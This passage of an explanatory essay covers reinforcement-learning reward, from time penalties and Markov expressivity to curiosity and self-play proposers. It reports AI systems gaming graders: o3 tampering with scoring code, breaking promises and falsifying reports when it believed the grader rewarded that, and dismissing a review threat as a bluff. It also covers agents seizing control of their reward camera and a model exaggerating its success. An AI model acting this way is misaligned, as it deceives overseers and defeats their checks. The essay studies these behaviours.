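−1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71

while staying forever scores −1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = −10. The robot learns to leave. With a reward of +1 a step, the preference reverses.

| Reward for each step | Leaving in three steps | Staying forever | Any policy, if there is no exit |
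|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2.71 | −10 | −10 |
| +1 | 2.71 | 10 | 10 |

The second row adds 2 to every reward in the first. In the quiz, adding the same amount everywhere changed nothing, because each choice collected it once. Here a robot that leaves collects the extra 2 for three steps and a robot that stays collects it forever, so leaving gains 5.42 and staying gains 20.

If somebody bricks up the exit, the robot scores −10 whether it paces, sits still or runs into the wall. The time penalty is the same as before, but it no longer guides the robot's behavior.

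The charge also affects what the robot does on the way out. Suppose it could do a two-step errand that earns a bonus on the second step and leaves the exit three steps away. The errand raises the total discounted charge from 2.71 to 4.10. Because the bonus is discounted too, it must be above about 1.54 for the errand to be worth doing. The bonus gives the robot a reason to do that particular errand, and the charge determines how much delay the bonus justifies.

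*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) describes a reward of this type for language-model agents that gather evidence before they answer. A simulator calculates what the agent should believe given the evidence so far, and the reward depends on how well each action suits that belief. In one example, answering before the evidence is sufficient gives a reward of −7.42, while taking one step too many reduces the reward only by a single step's discount. The agent therefore learns mainly not to answer too early. If the designers had penalized delay heavily and wrong answers lightly, the same method would have taught it to guess.

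The designer's reward isn't defined in terms of the exit, although someone watching the robot hurry there would probably say that it wants to get out. If the room also had an off switch one step away that ended the episode, a robot trained there would learn to use it, for a penalty of 1.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Many researchers in the field accept the "reward hypothesis", associated with Richard Sutton, which holds that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of some reward. David Abel and colleagues examined part of this idea in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). A Markov reward depends on the current situation and action, not on how the agent got there. They considered tasks that a person might specify by saying which policies are acceptable, by ranking policies, or by ranking whole courses of events. For each of these three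 methods, they proved that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

A simplified example shows why. The owner of a building wants a robot to patrol a circular corridor in either direction without ever turning back. Suppose some Markov reward gave both the clockwise and anticlockwise patrols the highest possible return. Then at every point in the corridor, a step in either direction would be among the best available. But a robot that moves back and forth between two spots, stepping clockwise at one and anticlockwise at the other, also takes only best steps, so it would score as well as the patrols.

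The owner can solve this by letting the robot remember which way it last moved. Its state then includes the direction, and the owner can reward it for keeping to that direction. So Abel and colleagues don't claim that every kind of reward fails. They set aside rewards that depend on the whole history, partly because learning from them may be impractical. With two possible actions at each step, more than a million 20-step histories are possible. They also give procedures that find a suitable Markov reward where one exists and report when none does.

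*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a Markov reward can't express some tasks in each of three classes: those with several objectives, those that involve attitudes to risk, and those that depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. An example of the last class is "Clean the building, but always stay able to get back to your charger."

The corridor's owner has a clear goal, but if the designer has to use a Markov reward, the robot will learn from a number that only approximates that goal. A goal is therefore not the same thing as a reward.

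### Whether the learner wants its reward

Even where a reward matches the designer's goal, the trained agent may pursue something else. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes a "puzzle of reward", in which reward must both provide the signals that update a learner and be what the learner tries to achieve. The policy-gradient formula meets the first demand, but it doesn't follow that it meets the second.

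Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued against that assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He imagines someone going for pizza with friends. The taste produces a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it. Those thoughts were mostly about the friends, the shop and the slice, and not about reward. Strengthening them therefore makes the person keener on pizza without making the person care about reward signals.

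Turner applies this to a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever was happening in the network at the time, probably the recognition of trash and the movements for grabbing it. Turner sees no reason for the robot to start pressing the button itself once it learns what the button does, because its decisions come from habits concerned with trash. Pressing the button would also train it to keep doing that instead of picking up trash.

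He calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Training seldom offers this choice. Selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, though people sometimes argue that it must. If the bin is the only red object in the room, training selects for going to red objects just as strongly as for getting high reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but many people use contraception.

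An experiment by Langosco and colleagues, published the same year, supports part of this. They rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent still tended to run to the right-hand end, so it had not learned to pursue the reward or the coin.

The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause. A visitor who presses a doorbell triggers the ring, but the electrician's wiring explains why the button rings a bell rather than opening the garage. On Turner's account, reward resembles the electrician. It explains why the agent has its motives but isn't what those motives aim at. After training, developers usually stop updating the network and no further rewards arrive, yet the policy keeps acting. So the agent doesn't need continuing rewards in order to act, though it might still act because it expects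 some.

Turner's argument is weaker on the question of which thoughts reward will strengthen. If the thought "This will earn me a high score" comes before a rewarded action, the update can strengthen that thought too. In 2022 Turner had in mind a robot that begins training without the concept of reward. He has since conceded that language models are trained on a lot of text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so he now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

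He also limited the essay to "model-free" methods like the one above, which adjust a policy without predicting what will happen next. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an AI safety forum, cites a reply from the independent writer gwern, who thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Part of gwern's case is that the training method doesn't determine what kind of agent it produces. A model-free method can produce a network that does its own planning, and that network may well aim for reward.

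### Agents that plan for reward

Some agents aim for reward because their builders designed them to. Such an agent uses a model of the world to predict the return from each plan, then carries out the plan with the highest predicted return. Suppose it can empty a bin once for a reward of 10, or tape a photograph of an empty bin over its sensor and receive 10 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the photograph yields a return of 100. If the agent's model includes the sensor, the agent will choose the photograph.

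Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made the general argument in "Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" (2011). They imagined ideal agents with a "delusion box" that lets them alter what they observe. An agent that maximises reward would use the box to show itself high rewards, but one that seeks knowledge would have no use for it, because it can't learn anything from observations it has made up.

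In "Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne asked how an agent would come to interfere with its reward if nobody told it where the reward came from. In their example, a box displays a number for how well the world is going, a camera reads the number, and the agent's reward is whatever the camera reads. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well, that its reward is the number on the box or that it is the number the camera reads. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a high number in front of the camera. If its reward follows the camera, it has a reason to keep the paper there and to stop anyone from taking it away.

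Their conclusion depends on several assumptions, including that the agent can form both hypotheses, that it expects to gain more from the experiment than it loses, and that it has enough options to beat people in a contest for control of the camera. Joscha Bach makes a similar prediction about any superintelligence in his half-joking "Lebowski theorem". Turner accepts that an ideal reward-maximiser would behave like this, but disputes whether the agents people train resemble one.

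An agent can plan without aiming for reward. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* compares a learner that has a model of the world to an agent with desires and a little demon that manipulates them. The agent might plan how to get pizza, and the demon would use the result to adjust how much the agent wants pizza next time. If the agent ranks its plans by predicted future reward, then reward is its target, but it need not be if the agent ranks them by desires that past rewards have shaped.

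### Teaching a model false facts about its grader

Researchers can't tell from a language model's design which of these it resembles, so they have to test its behaviour. Cheating alone is weak evidence that a model is pursuing a high score, because it may just have a habit of editing any test file it finds. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks, for example by tampering with the code that measured its performance. An Anthropic experiment from 2024 supports Turner's view. The model in it could rewrite its own reward function but, even after training on milder kinds of cheating, did so in well under 1% of trials.

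Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, designed a more direct test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). A model trying to do what its developers intend and a model trying to please its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, a tester has to make the model believe that what the grader rewards differs from what the developers intend.

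They did this by training two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles, memos and transcripts of meetings. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a compact way of building lists in Python, called a comprehension, and users preferred ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. Each copy read roughly 9,000 documents, none of which showed a model acting on the preferences. Both copies then did the same coding tasks. The measure is

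rate of comprehensions when the grader likes them − rate when users like them

If the first copy used comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 10%, the gap would be 80 percentage points in the direction the grader favoured.

Telling the model the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might have recognised that it was being tested. The researchers described two authorities at once because, in early trials with documents describing only one, they could not tell whom the model was pleasing. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and began using them.

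Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one the user and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right authority every time. The least encouraging result came on three other sets of tasks, where the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to the model's training, which had to overcome an existing lean towards the grader. They are probably right, since the training did move the model towards users.

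They then tested copies of o3 that OpenAI had saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and the leadership, changed comparatively little.

Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost while the leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

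| Stage of o3's training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model's honesty depended much more on the grader than the early model's did. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early model, so it hadn't simply become less honest. In one transcript, which the researchers picked for its clarity, the model recalls that the leadership treats broken promises as a failure. It works out that the grader's tests will fail unless it edits the file, then makes the promise and breaks it. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. However, the early model broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents, perhaps because both discussed honesty so much.

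The method also picked out two models that Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, had rewarded for passing tests by any means. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the version of gpt-oss-120b that cheated, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 compared with 2. A narrow habit of editing test files wouldn't explain the larger gaps, because the invented documents never mentioned test files.

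These results come mostly from short programming tasks, and the rise over time comes from a single training run. The released version of o3 had safety training that these copies lacked. However, Højmark and colleagues cite some independent evidence from Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader during training, its behaviour changed and its reward fell, which suggests that the model had been using that representation to earn reward.

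### What the grader's approval might be for

If Turner is right about ordinary training, the promise test needs an explanation other than a desire for reward, and there are several. Højmark and colleagues measure whether a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, but they note that this doesn't reveal whether approval is a final goal or an instrumental one. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds motives close to a desire for reward. A model might want training to reinforce its behaviour, for example, or want developers to deploy it. A model that wanted only deployment might pass up an easy reward if taking it would alarm the developers.

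Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that o3 increasingly reasoned about grading and oversight during part of its reinforcement learning, even in games (*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI alignment blog). A companion post, *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, describes a small test of what such reasoning leads to. The model is told what kind of number to output and given a hint that an odd number, which would violate the instruction, would earn reward. Late in training, o3 followed the hint more often than it had earlier, and more often than the released version did. It didn't follow the hint when the label said "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward", so it wasn't just responding to any conspicuous hint. It even worked out hints written in a programming language designed to be nearly unreadable.

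The researchers told the model that following the hint would be misaligned and that humans would review its reasoning if it did. It still sometimes followed the hint, and in some cases it persuaded itself that the threat of review was a bluff. The post concludes that "we can't tell what it is". The behavior could reflect a simple appetite for reward, since a model with a secret long-term plan would presumably behave better under observation. But a scheming model might also follow the hint if it expected that nobody would retrain a system over an odd number.

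The blogger nostalgebraist offers a more deflationary explanation in *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* (2026), which contrasts "reward-instilled reflexes" with "flexible reward-pursuit". According to METR, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. Yet nostalgebraist uses Sol almost every day for programming and hasn't seen it cheat. Other bad habits persist, but they don't seem to serve a goal. For example, Claude Opus will readily agree that a user dislikes it when the model exaggerates its own success, and then exaggerate again. If it were exaggerating to please the user, it should stop once it learns that the user dislikes it.

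This is the same test as opening the door for the woman with the gravel. The exaggerating model fails it and so seems to be acting from habit. The late copies of o3 pass it, because changing what they believed about the grader raised their rate of promise-breaking from 9% to 87%. One of the researchers behind that result raised it in the comments, and nostalgebraist replied that he was already convinced that models adapt to what they think a grader wants. By then the two mainly disagreed about how much of a model's everyday behaviour this explains. A model can probably have both reflexes and pursuits, with the pursuits appearing mostly in tasks that look like tests.

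### Whether a desire consists of reward

In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), the philosopher Timothy Schroeder argues that to desire *p* is to have a representation of *p* that acts as a reward, meaning that it helps produce the signal that drives a certain kind of learning. In people, he identifies this signal with the release of dopamine. On this theory, a father wants his daughter to pass her exam if the news that she has passed would help produce that signal. Desires also usually move people to act, and satisfying them usually brings pleasure, but Schroeder argues that these are only common effects of desire.

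Tan applies the theory to machines in *Can machines have desires?*, arguing that the link to reward and learning is essential to desire, but that tendencies to act or feel in certain ways may not be. If so, it is easier to credit a program with desires, because the program doesn't need to feel anything.

Schroeder's theory conflicts with Turner's essay less than it may seem to. The father wants his daughter to pass and may never have heard of dopamine. Reward makes his state a desire without being what he desires. Similarly, a robot could want the trash in the bin because seeing it there produces a learning signal, without wanting the signal.

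However, Schroeder's theory seems to have the surprising implication that most language models have no desires, because nothing a model represents drives any learning once developers stop training it. This would be true even of a model that works on a bug for ten hours. On Michael Smith's account, that model could want to fix the bug, because it is disposed to change the code until the bug is gone. The human case seems to favour Smith. If an injury stopped a woman from learning anything new but she still walked to the tap whenever she was thirsty, most people would say that she wanted water. A defender of Schroeder could answer that her brain still treats water as a reward and only the later stages of learning have failed, but this answer doesn't apply to a model whose grader has been switched off.

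Even during training, it is unclear whose desire it would be. The grader registers that the tests have passed and produces the reward, while the model that writes the code may represent something else. Schroeder's definition requires the creature's own representation to produce the reward, so it fits the model and the grader together better than the model alone.

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), Patrick Butlin asks the related question of which learning systems are agents. He compares reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples of the correct output. Systems of both kinds learn to respond differently to different inputs, which is enough to make them agents by Dretske's standard. Butlin thinks this standard is too broad. An image classifier's label for one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next, but each step taken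 by the robot near the exit determines where it will be and what it can do from there. Reinforcement learning responds to this "instrumental value" of outputs, and Butlin concludes that only systems trained this way are agents.

In a second paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, he argues that ordinary reinforcement learners meet the conditions for a minimal form of agency. Those that use a model to search ahead come closer to acting for reasons, because they can choose a step based on what it would lead to.

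Butlin's criterion gives the robot by the exit a stronger claim to having a goal than a thermostat has, because the robot has learned to take a step that is penalised as much as any other for the sake of what comes after. The criterion doesn't fully settle which goal the robot has. "Reach the exit" and "stop the penalties" predict the same steps unless there is also a switch that turns the penalties off. Moving a trained robot to a room with both an exit and a switch would show which description fits it better, provided it could recognise what the switch does. Langosco's agent with the missing coin suggests that neither description may fit.

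### Rewards that depend on a goal

In all these accounts, the reward is given and the goal, if any, results from it. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reviews evidence from psychology and neuroscience that in people, reward also depends on the goal.

Whether an outcome counts as a reward depends on a person's goal. A runner who finishes a marathon in 3 hours 58 minutes may be delighted if she had hoped to beat four hours, but miserable if she had hoped for 3:45. People can also treat a new and otherwise neutral outcome as a reward straight away, and learn from it, if it fits what they are trying to do. People asked to choose the worst of several items instead of the best take longer to decide about the valuable ones, although the items are worth as much as before.

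Even food works somewhat like this, since a burger does little for someone who has just eaten. Some theories therefore define a primary reward as a reduction in the gap between the body's present state and the state it needs:

reward = gap before − gap after

If a hungry person is 5 units short of what she needs and a sandwich supplies 3, the gap shrinks by 3 and the reward is 3. If she is only 1 unit short, the same sandwich leaves her with 2 units too many. An excess also counts as a gap, so the gap has grown by 1 and the reward is −1. This looks a lot like GPS measuring its distance from a target formula, since the gap that defines the problem also determines the reward for reducing it.

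On this view, goals shape an agent's states and actions as well as its rewards. Molinaro and Collins describe two skiers on the same slope, one looking for friends and the other racing, who notice different things and consider different movements. In standard reinforcement learning, an engineer defines the states, actions and rewards in advance, but the skiers need a goal before they can settle any of them.

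But the skiers' goals have to come from somewhere. Molinaro and Collins suggest that people choose goals largely by their value, and learn that value from experience, from other people or by working out what a goal would lead to. They admit that this makes the theory "somewhat circular", because goals have value because of rewards and outcomes are rewarding because of goals. They think this could be a strength, since habits and addictions may work that way. For example, a man drinks because he finds drinking rewarding, and he finds it more rewarding the more he organises his evenings around it.

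Goals can be learned from rewards and can also determine what counts as a reward. This circularity is harmless if the two happen at different times. A runner may have learned from last year's race to value finishing under four hours, and that goal can then determine whether this year's race is rewarding. If we trace such goals back far enough, we should reach something that nobody had to learn, such as a newborn's hunger. An artificial learner has no such starting point unless someone builds one in. Engineers usually supply a reward for an external task, though some reward the learner for surprise or for its own progress.

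## A learner rewarded for finding problems it can still learn from

An intrinsic reward is one that a program computes from the agent's own learning or surprise. Engineers turned to it for a practical reason. If the only outside reward in a maze lies at the exit, a learner that wanders at random may never reach it, and then it has nothing to learn from. They often give the learner a mixture of the two at each step:

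r = rₑ + β × rᵢ

where rₑ is the outside reward, rᵢ is the intrinsic reward, and β sets how much the intrinsic reward counts. If rₑ is zero everywhere, only the intrinsic reward directs the learner, and nobody has told it which problem to work on.

### Surprise and progress

Suppose an agent has a model that predicts what it will observe after each action. The prediction error is the difference between the prediction and what the agent then observes. One rule sets the reward equal to this error, so the agent gets the most reward where its predictions are worst. Another sets the reward equal to the drop in error since the model's last update, so the agent gets the most reward where it is learning fastest.

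Imagine a room where the agent can watch static on a television, flick a light switch or roll a ball down a slope. It practises each for a while.

| Activity | Error before practice | Error after practice | Reward for surprise (latest error) | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching static | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Flicking the switch | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Rolling the ball | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

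An agent rewarded for surprise will keep watching the static, because practice never reduces its prediction error. An agent rewarded for progress will roll the ball instead. If further practice lowers its error on the ball to 0.3 and then to 0.25, its reward falls to 0.1 and then to 0.05. If a drum then offers a reward of 0.08, the agent will switch to the drum, although it still can't predict the ball perfectly.

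Researchers call uncertainty about the ball epistemic, because it comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with experience. They call uncertainty about the static aleatoric, because it comes from chance. The surprise rule doesn't distinguish between the two, and improving the agent's model won't solve this, since even a perfect model of a fair die can't predict the next roll.

### Curious agents in 2018

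*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested the surprise rule in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a walking robot and two mazes. In most experiments the agents received no outside reward, and the researchers used the game score only to measure how well the agents played.

The researchers also hid the end-of-game signal from the agents, because agents could have used it to score well without curiosity. In Breakout, where a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, a learner can get a high score just from a reward of 1 for every moment it stays alive. That reward is like the clock with a way out in the previous section.

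With the two best ways of encoding the screen, the agents scored higher than random play in 70% and 75% of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., an agent reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both sides in a game of Pong, the rallies eventually became so long that they broke the program running the game.

In Breakout, an agent rewarded for surprise can also score well. Each brick the ball removes leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict. Running out of lives brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times and which offers little surprise, so it learned to stay alive.

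Burda and colleagues suggest that curious agents do well partly because designers arrange games so that a player who keeps finding new things also makes progress. Curious agents could do worse than random play when exploring had little to do with the score, as they did in Atlantis and Ice Hockey.

None of the games had a source of endless randomness that trapped the agents, so the researchers built a test with one. They first put a reward in a maze of nine rooms, in the room farthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, while agents also rewarded for surprise usually learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that changed the channel at random, learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the reward consistently with enough training. An agent with no outside reward would have had even less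 reason to leave the television.

### Rewarding the fall in error

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for improvements in its predictions as early as 1991, but researchers have found it hard to measure improvement reliably. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use two neural networks. One predicts the next observation, and the other predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is

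rᵢ = expected log error before the update − log error now

The second network is there because comparing the old and new models on a single observation can give a negative result even when the agent has learned something. Averaging over many observations makes the estimate steadier.

With the logarithm, the agent's reward depends on the proportion by which its error falls. A fall from 0.6 to 0.4 earns about 0.41, and so does a fall from 0.06 to 0.04. With plain subtraction, the second fall would earn a tenth as much as the first, and the agent would move on to something else sooner. The designer therefore has to decide how much to reward small improvements when the error is already low.

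Hou and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car in a valley. In a noisy version, one action replaced the agent's view of the car with random numbers. The table gives the share of possible situations that the agent visited during training.

| What earns the intrinsic reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
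| Surprise, in one of the 2018 versions | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise hardly affected the agent rewarded for progress, but without noise it explored less than the other two. These figures come from only five runs each, and the results for progress varied a lot from run to run. In a three-room maze, the agent rewarded for progress did best when either of two kinds of noise was present, while an agent rewarded for novelty did slightly better when there was no noise. Rewarding progress seems worthwhile if the environment is likely to contain a source of noise, such as a television.

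### A model that writes its own exercises

The agents above choose among things that already exist, but the language model in *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes up the problems it solves. Each problem involves a short program, an input and the program's output. For instance, the program might double a number and add 1, so an input of 3 gives an output of 7.

As the proposer, the model writes a program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. As the solver, the same model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or write the program from several input-output pairs and a short description. The researchers supplied one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged. After that, the proposer received a few of its own earlier exercises and an instruction to write something different.

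The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. To reward the proposer, the researchers have the solver attempt each exercise several times and work out *s*, the share of attempts that succeed. The proposer's reward is 0 if *s* is 0 or 1, and otherwise

1 − *s*

| Correct answers in eight attempts | Solve rate *s* | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
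| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues write that exercises of moderate difficulty earn the most reward, but their formula gives the highest reward to exercises that the solver almost never gets right.

The researchers also describe the model as proposing tasks that maximise its learning progress, but *s* measures how hard an exercise is now, not how much the solver would learn from it. This brings back the noisy television problem. If a program printed the result of a coin toss, the solver would always be right about half the time, and the proposer would keep earning about 0.5. To exclude programs whose output varies, the researchers run each one twice and reject it if the outputs differ. A coin toss would still pass half the time. A program that thoroughly scrambles its input and prints whether the result is odd would always pass, and the solver might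 never do better than guessing.

The method raised one 7-billion-parameter model's average on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all its exercises were about code. The model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected. "Zero" here means only that nobody supplied exercises, since the model had already learned from a great deal of human writing and code.

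The proposer's reward seems to have contributed little to this. When the researchers rewarded only the solver and left the proposer untrained, the average fell by just 1.4 points. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeats the comparison with another 7-billion-parameter model and reports that rewarding the proposer raised the coding average from 55.0 to 56.9 but left mathematics about the same. The comparison is rough because the version with the untrained proposer was run only once. Still, most of the improvement seems to have come from having plenty of exercises with answers a computer could check, and less from rewarding the proposer for choosing good ones.

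A version trained from a Llama model sometimes produced worrying text, including a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The reward had nothing to do with outsmarting humans, and a few odd lines are weak evidence of a motive. But Zhao and colleagues reasonably conclude that people still need to monitor a system that sets its own exercises.

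### Successors in 2026

Later researchers have mostly kept the proposer and solver and changed what earns the proposer its reward. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), these rewards generally favor problems that the solver sometimes gets right. R-Zero, for example, rewards the proposer when the solver is uncertain and penalizes it for repetition. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes a system that records why the solver keeps making mistakes and writes new questions about those causes.

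*CompassPlay* points out that two problems with the same solve rate can differ in how much they teach. Its method scores a proposed exercise by whether a training step on it would change the network in the same direction as a step on a small set of reference problems. The score runs from 1 for the same direction to −1 for the opposite one. In coding, the researchers used 32 mathematics problems as the reference. Compared with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward, the new score improved average results by 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics. But people had written the reference problems, so the proposer now had a target set by humans.

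The same method went wrong in a test on proving theorems, where the proposer could see its reference theorem and learned to copy it. After 75 rounds, 96% of the conjectures that qualified for a reward were close copies, many with only the names changed. The researchers reduced the copying by multiplying the reward by a measure of how much each conjecture differed from the reference theorem.

A method called SOAR measures progress directly. It trains a copy of the solver on a group of proposed problems, tests the copy, and rewards the proposer for the improvement. This is the closest of these methods to the rule that picked the ball, but it needs a lot of computation. In *CompassPlay*, a reconstruction of SOAR took 109 hours of processor time for 20 training steps, compared with 95 hours for 200 steps of the less compute-intensive method.

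In *Explorer-Zero*, Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to longer tasks, such as ones that involve several phone apps. Their proposer explores the simulated apps, announces a task and then carries it out, which shows that the task is possible. It saves the state of the apps at several points as it does so. A solver that completes only two of a task's four parts gets a reward of 0.5, so it has something to learn from even if it never finishes the task.

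The proposer's reward for difficulty is

1 − |2*s* − 1|

which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. The proposer also gets a bonus for dividing the task into parts and for using a variety of actions. A model with 30 billion parameters trained this way completed 59.7% of the test tasks, compared with 62.7% after training on tasks written by people. Those tasks had taken five months of human work.

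### Whether the problem itself is the motive

This looks like the best candidate so far for a problem that is also the motive for solving it. The agent rolls the ball without being told to, because it hasn't mastered it. Its reward is the gap in its skill before practice minus the gap after. One theory calculates the reward of food to a hungry person in the same way.

Success then removes the motive. Once the agent can predict the ball as well as it ever will, it gets no more reward for rolling it. GPS also stops once it has closed its gap, but its work is then finished, whereas the curious learner has to find another problem or it will have no reason to do one thing rather than another. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), which has a model write optimisation problems for itself, describes the same process from the proposer's side. As the solver improves, it learns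 less from easy problems, which pushes the proposer towards harder ones. Unlike hunger, which returns by itself after a meal, a mastered problem motivates the agent again only if it forgets what it learned.

But the problem can't be the whole motive. The agent rewarded for progress ignores the static, even though it has the largest gap of the three activities. The ball attracts the agent because its gap is shrinking, and whether it shrinks depends on both the ball and what the agent already knows.

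A sceptic could go further and argue that an exercise's appeal comes entirely from the designer's rule. The best support for this is that two rules can rank the same exercises in opposite orders for the same solver. The rule in *Absolute Zero* gives 0.875 to an exercise that the solver gets right one time in eight and 0.5 to one that it gets right half the time. The rule used by Liu and colleagues gives those exercises 0.25 and 1.

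The copied theorems are also evidence for the sceptic's view. A mathematician who is curious about a theorem gets nothing from seeing it again with the variables renamed. The proposer kept producing such copies because they earned a high reward, so it can't have been attracted by the theorems themselves.

In *Absolute Zero*, too, the proposer chooses an exercise without having seen whether the solver gets it right half the time. Its prompt contains some earlier exercises but not their solve rates. The solve rate matters only afterwards, when the reward makes similar exercises more or less likely. The model may have some idea of what it can solve, since the same network does both jobs, but it could also have just picked up a habit of writing programs of a certain length.

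The sceptic is right that the rule explains why unmastered problems attract these learners at all. But the rule doesn't refer to the ball or the drum, and it stays the same when the agent moves from one to the other, so it can't explain the move without the fact that the agent has nearly mastered the ball. In Dretske's doorbell example, most people asked why the bell is ringing now would mention the visitor who pressed the button, not the wiring. Here the rule is the wiring, put in place by the designer, and the half-learned problem plays the visitor's role.

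### Rats and schoolchildren

People and animals seem to seek out problems even when no engineer rewards them for it. Hebb mentions unpublished studies by two colleagues at McGill, Mahut and Havelka, who let rats choose between a direct route to food and a longer one that varied from trial to trial and required them to search. The rats very often took the harder route.

Hunger can't easily explain this, because both routes led to food. But the result doesn't show whether the rats liked learning or just liked variety. A route that keeps changing may be a rat's version of the noisy television. One could test this by adding a long route that stays the same. Rats seeking progress should lose interest in both this route and one that changes at random as they run out of things to learn about each. Rats seeking surprise would keep choosing the random route.

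Hebb's other example is an experiment he ran at a city school. He told all 600 or so pupils, aged 6 to 15, that they no longer had to do any work. If they disturbed others, their punishment was to go out and play, and if they behaved well, they could do more work. In a day or two, all of them found that, within limits, they preferred working. They also learned more arithmetic than pupils in previous years.

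Calling play a punishment may have made it less appealing to the pupils, and they may have enjoyed the playground less while their friends were indoors. Hebb accepts that people sometimes tackle problems for social prestige, though he thinks puzzles can also be attractive in themselves. Teachers also set the pupils problems at a suitable level, much as game designers had done for the curious agents of 2018.

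According to Hebb's account of arousal, mild puzzles attract people. These puzzles resemble exercises that the solver gets right half the time, although his account isn't about how much anyone learns. He admitted that only some problems are attractive and that psychologists still had to "work out the rules". Engineers need the rules from the start, because they can't reward the proposer without a formula.

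Children's liking for puzzles can be their own, like a newborn's hunger, even if their rule and the rats' came from evolution, as the sceptic might say. A rule that a designer wrote can be a learner's own in the same way. The copied theorems are a better reason for doubt than the rule's origin.

### Robots with purposes set by people

A learner that finds its own problems may find ones that are no use to anybody. In *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) point out that robots that learn this way "get hooked" on any experience that counts as interesting. Whatever a robot learns in a laboratory with a few objects will probably be useful later, but a real home has endless things to learn, and the robot might explore by searching somebody's bag or breaking a glass.

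They propose to guide this exploration with a hierarchy. The top level is a purpose, which is what people want from the robot, such as having fruit sorted into different containers. The robot's own representation of the purpose, which they call a desire, isn't specific to any kitchen. When the robot arrives in a kitchen, it has to discover goals that would satisfy the desire there, such as bananas in the basket and pineapples in the case. In another kitchen, the same desire might lead it to put apples in a pot and pears on a plate.

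Some of a robot's desires are needs, which a designer builds in, such as keeping the battery charged. Others are missions, which the robot learns from its users. Curiosity can also be a need. For example, a designer might give the robot a need for pictures of fruit so that it learns to tell one kind from another. The robot would then have a reason to examine a mango it had never seen, and less reason to watch television.

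A robot can't learn its first mission without some reason to find out what its user wants, and Baldassarre and colleagues accept that this reason must come from a need or from the way its designers built it to learn. So the robot can discover many of its goals, but its search for them starts from something a person built into it.

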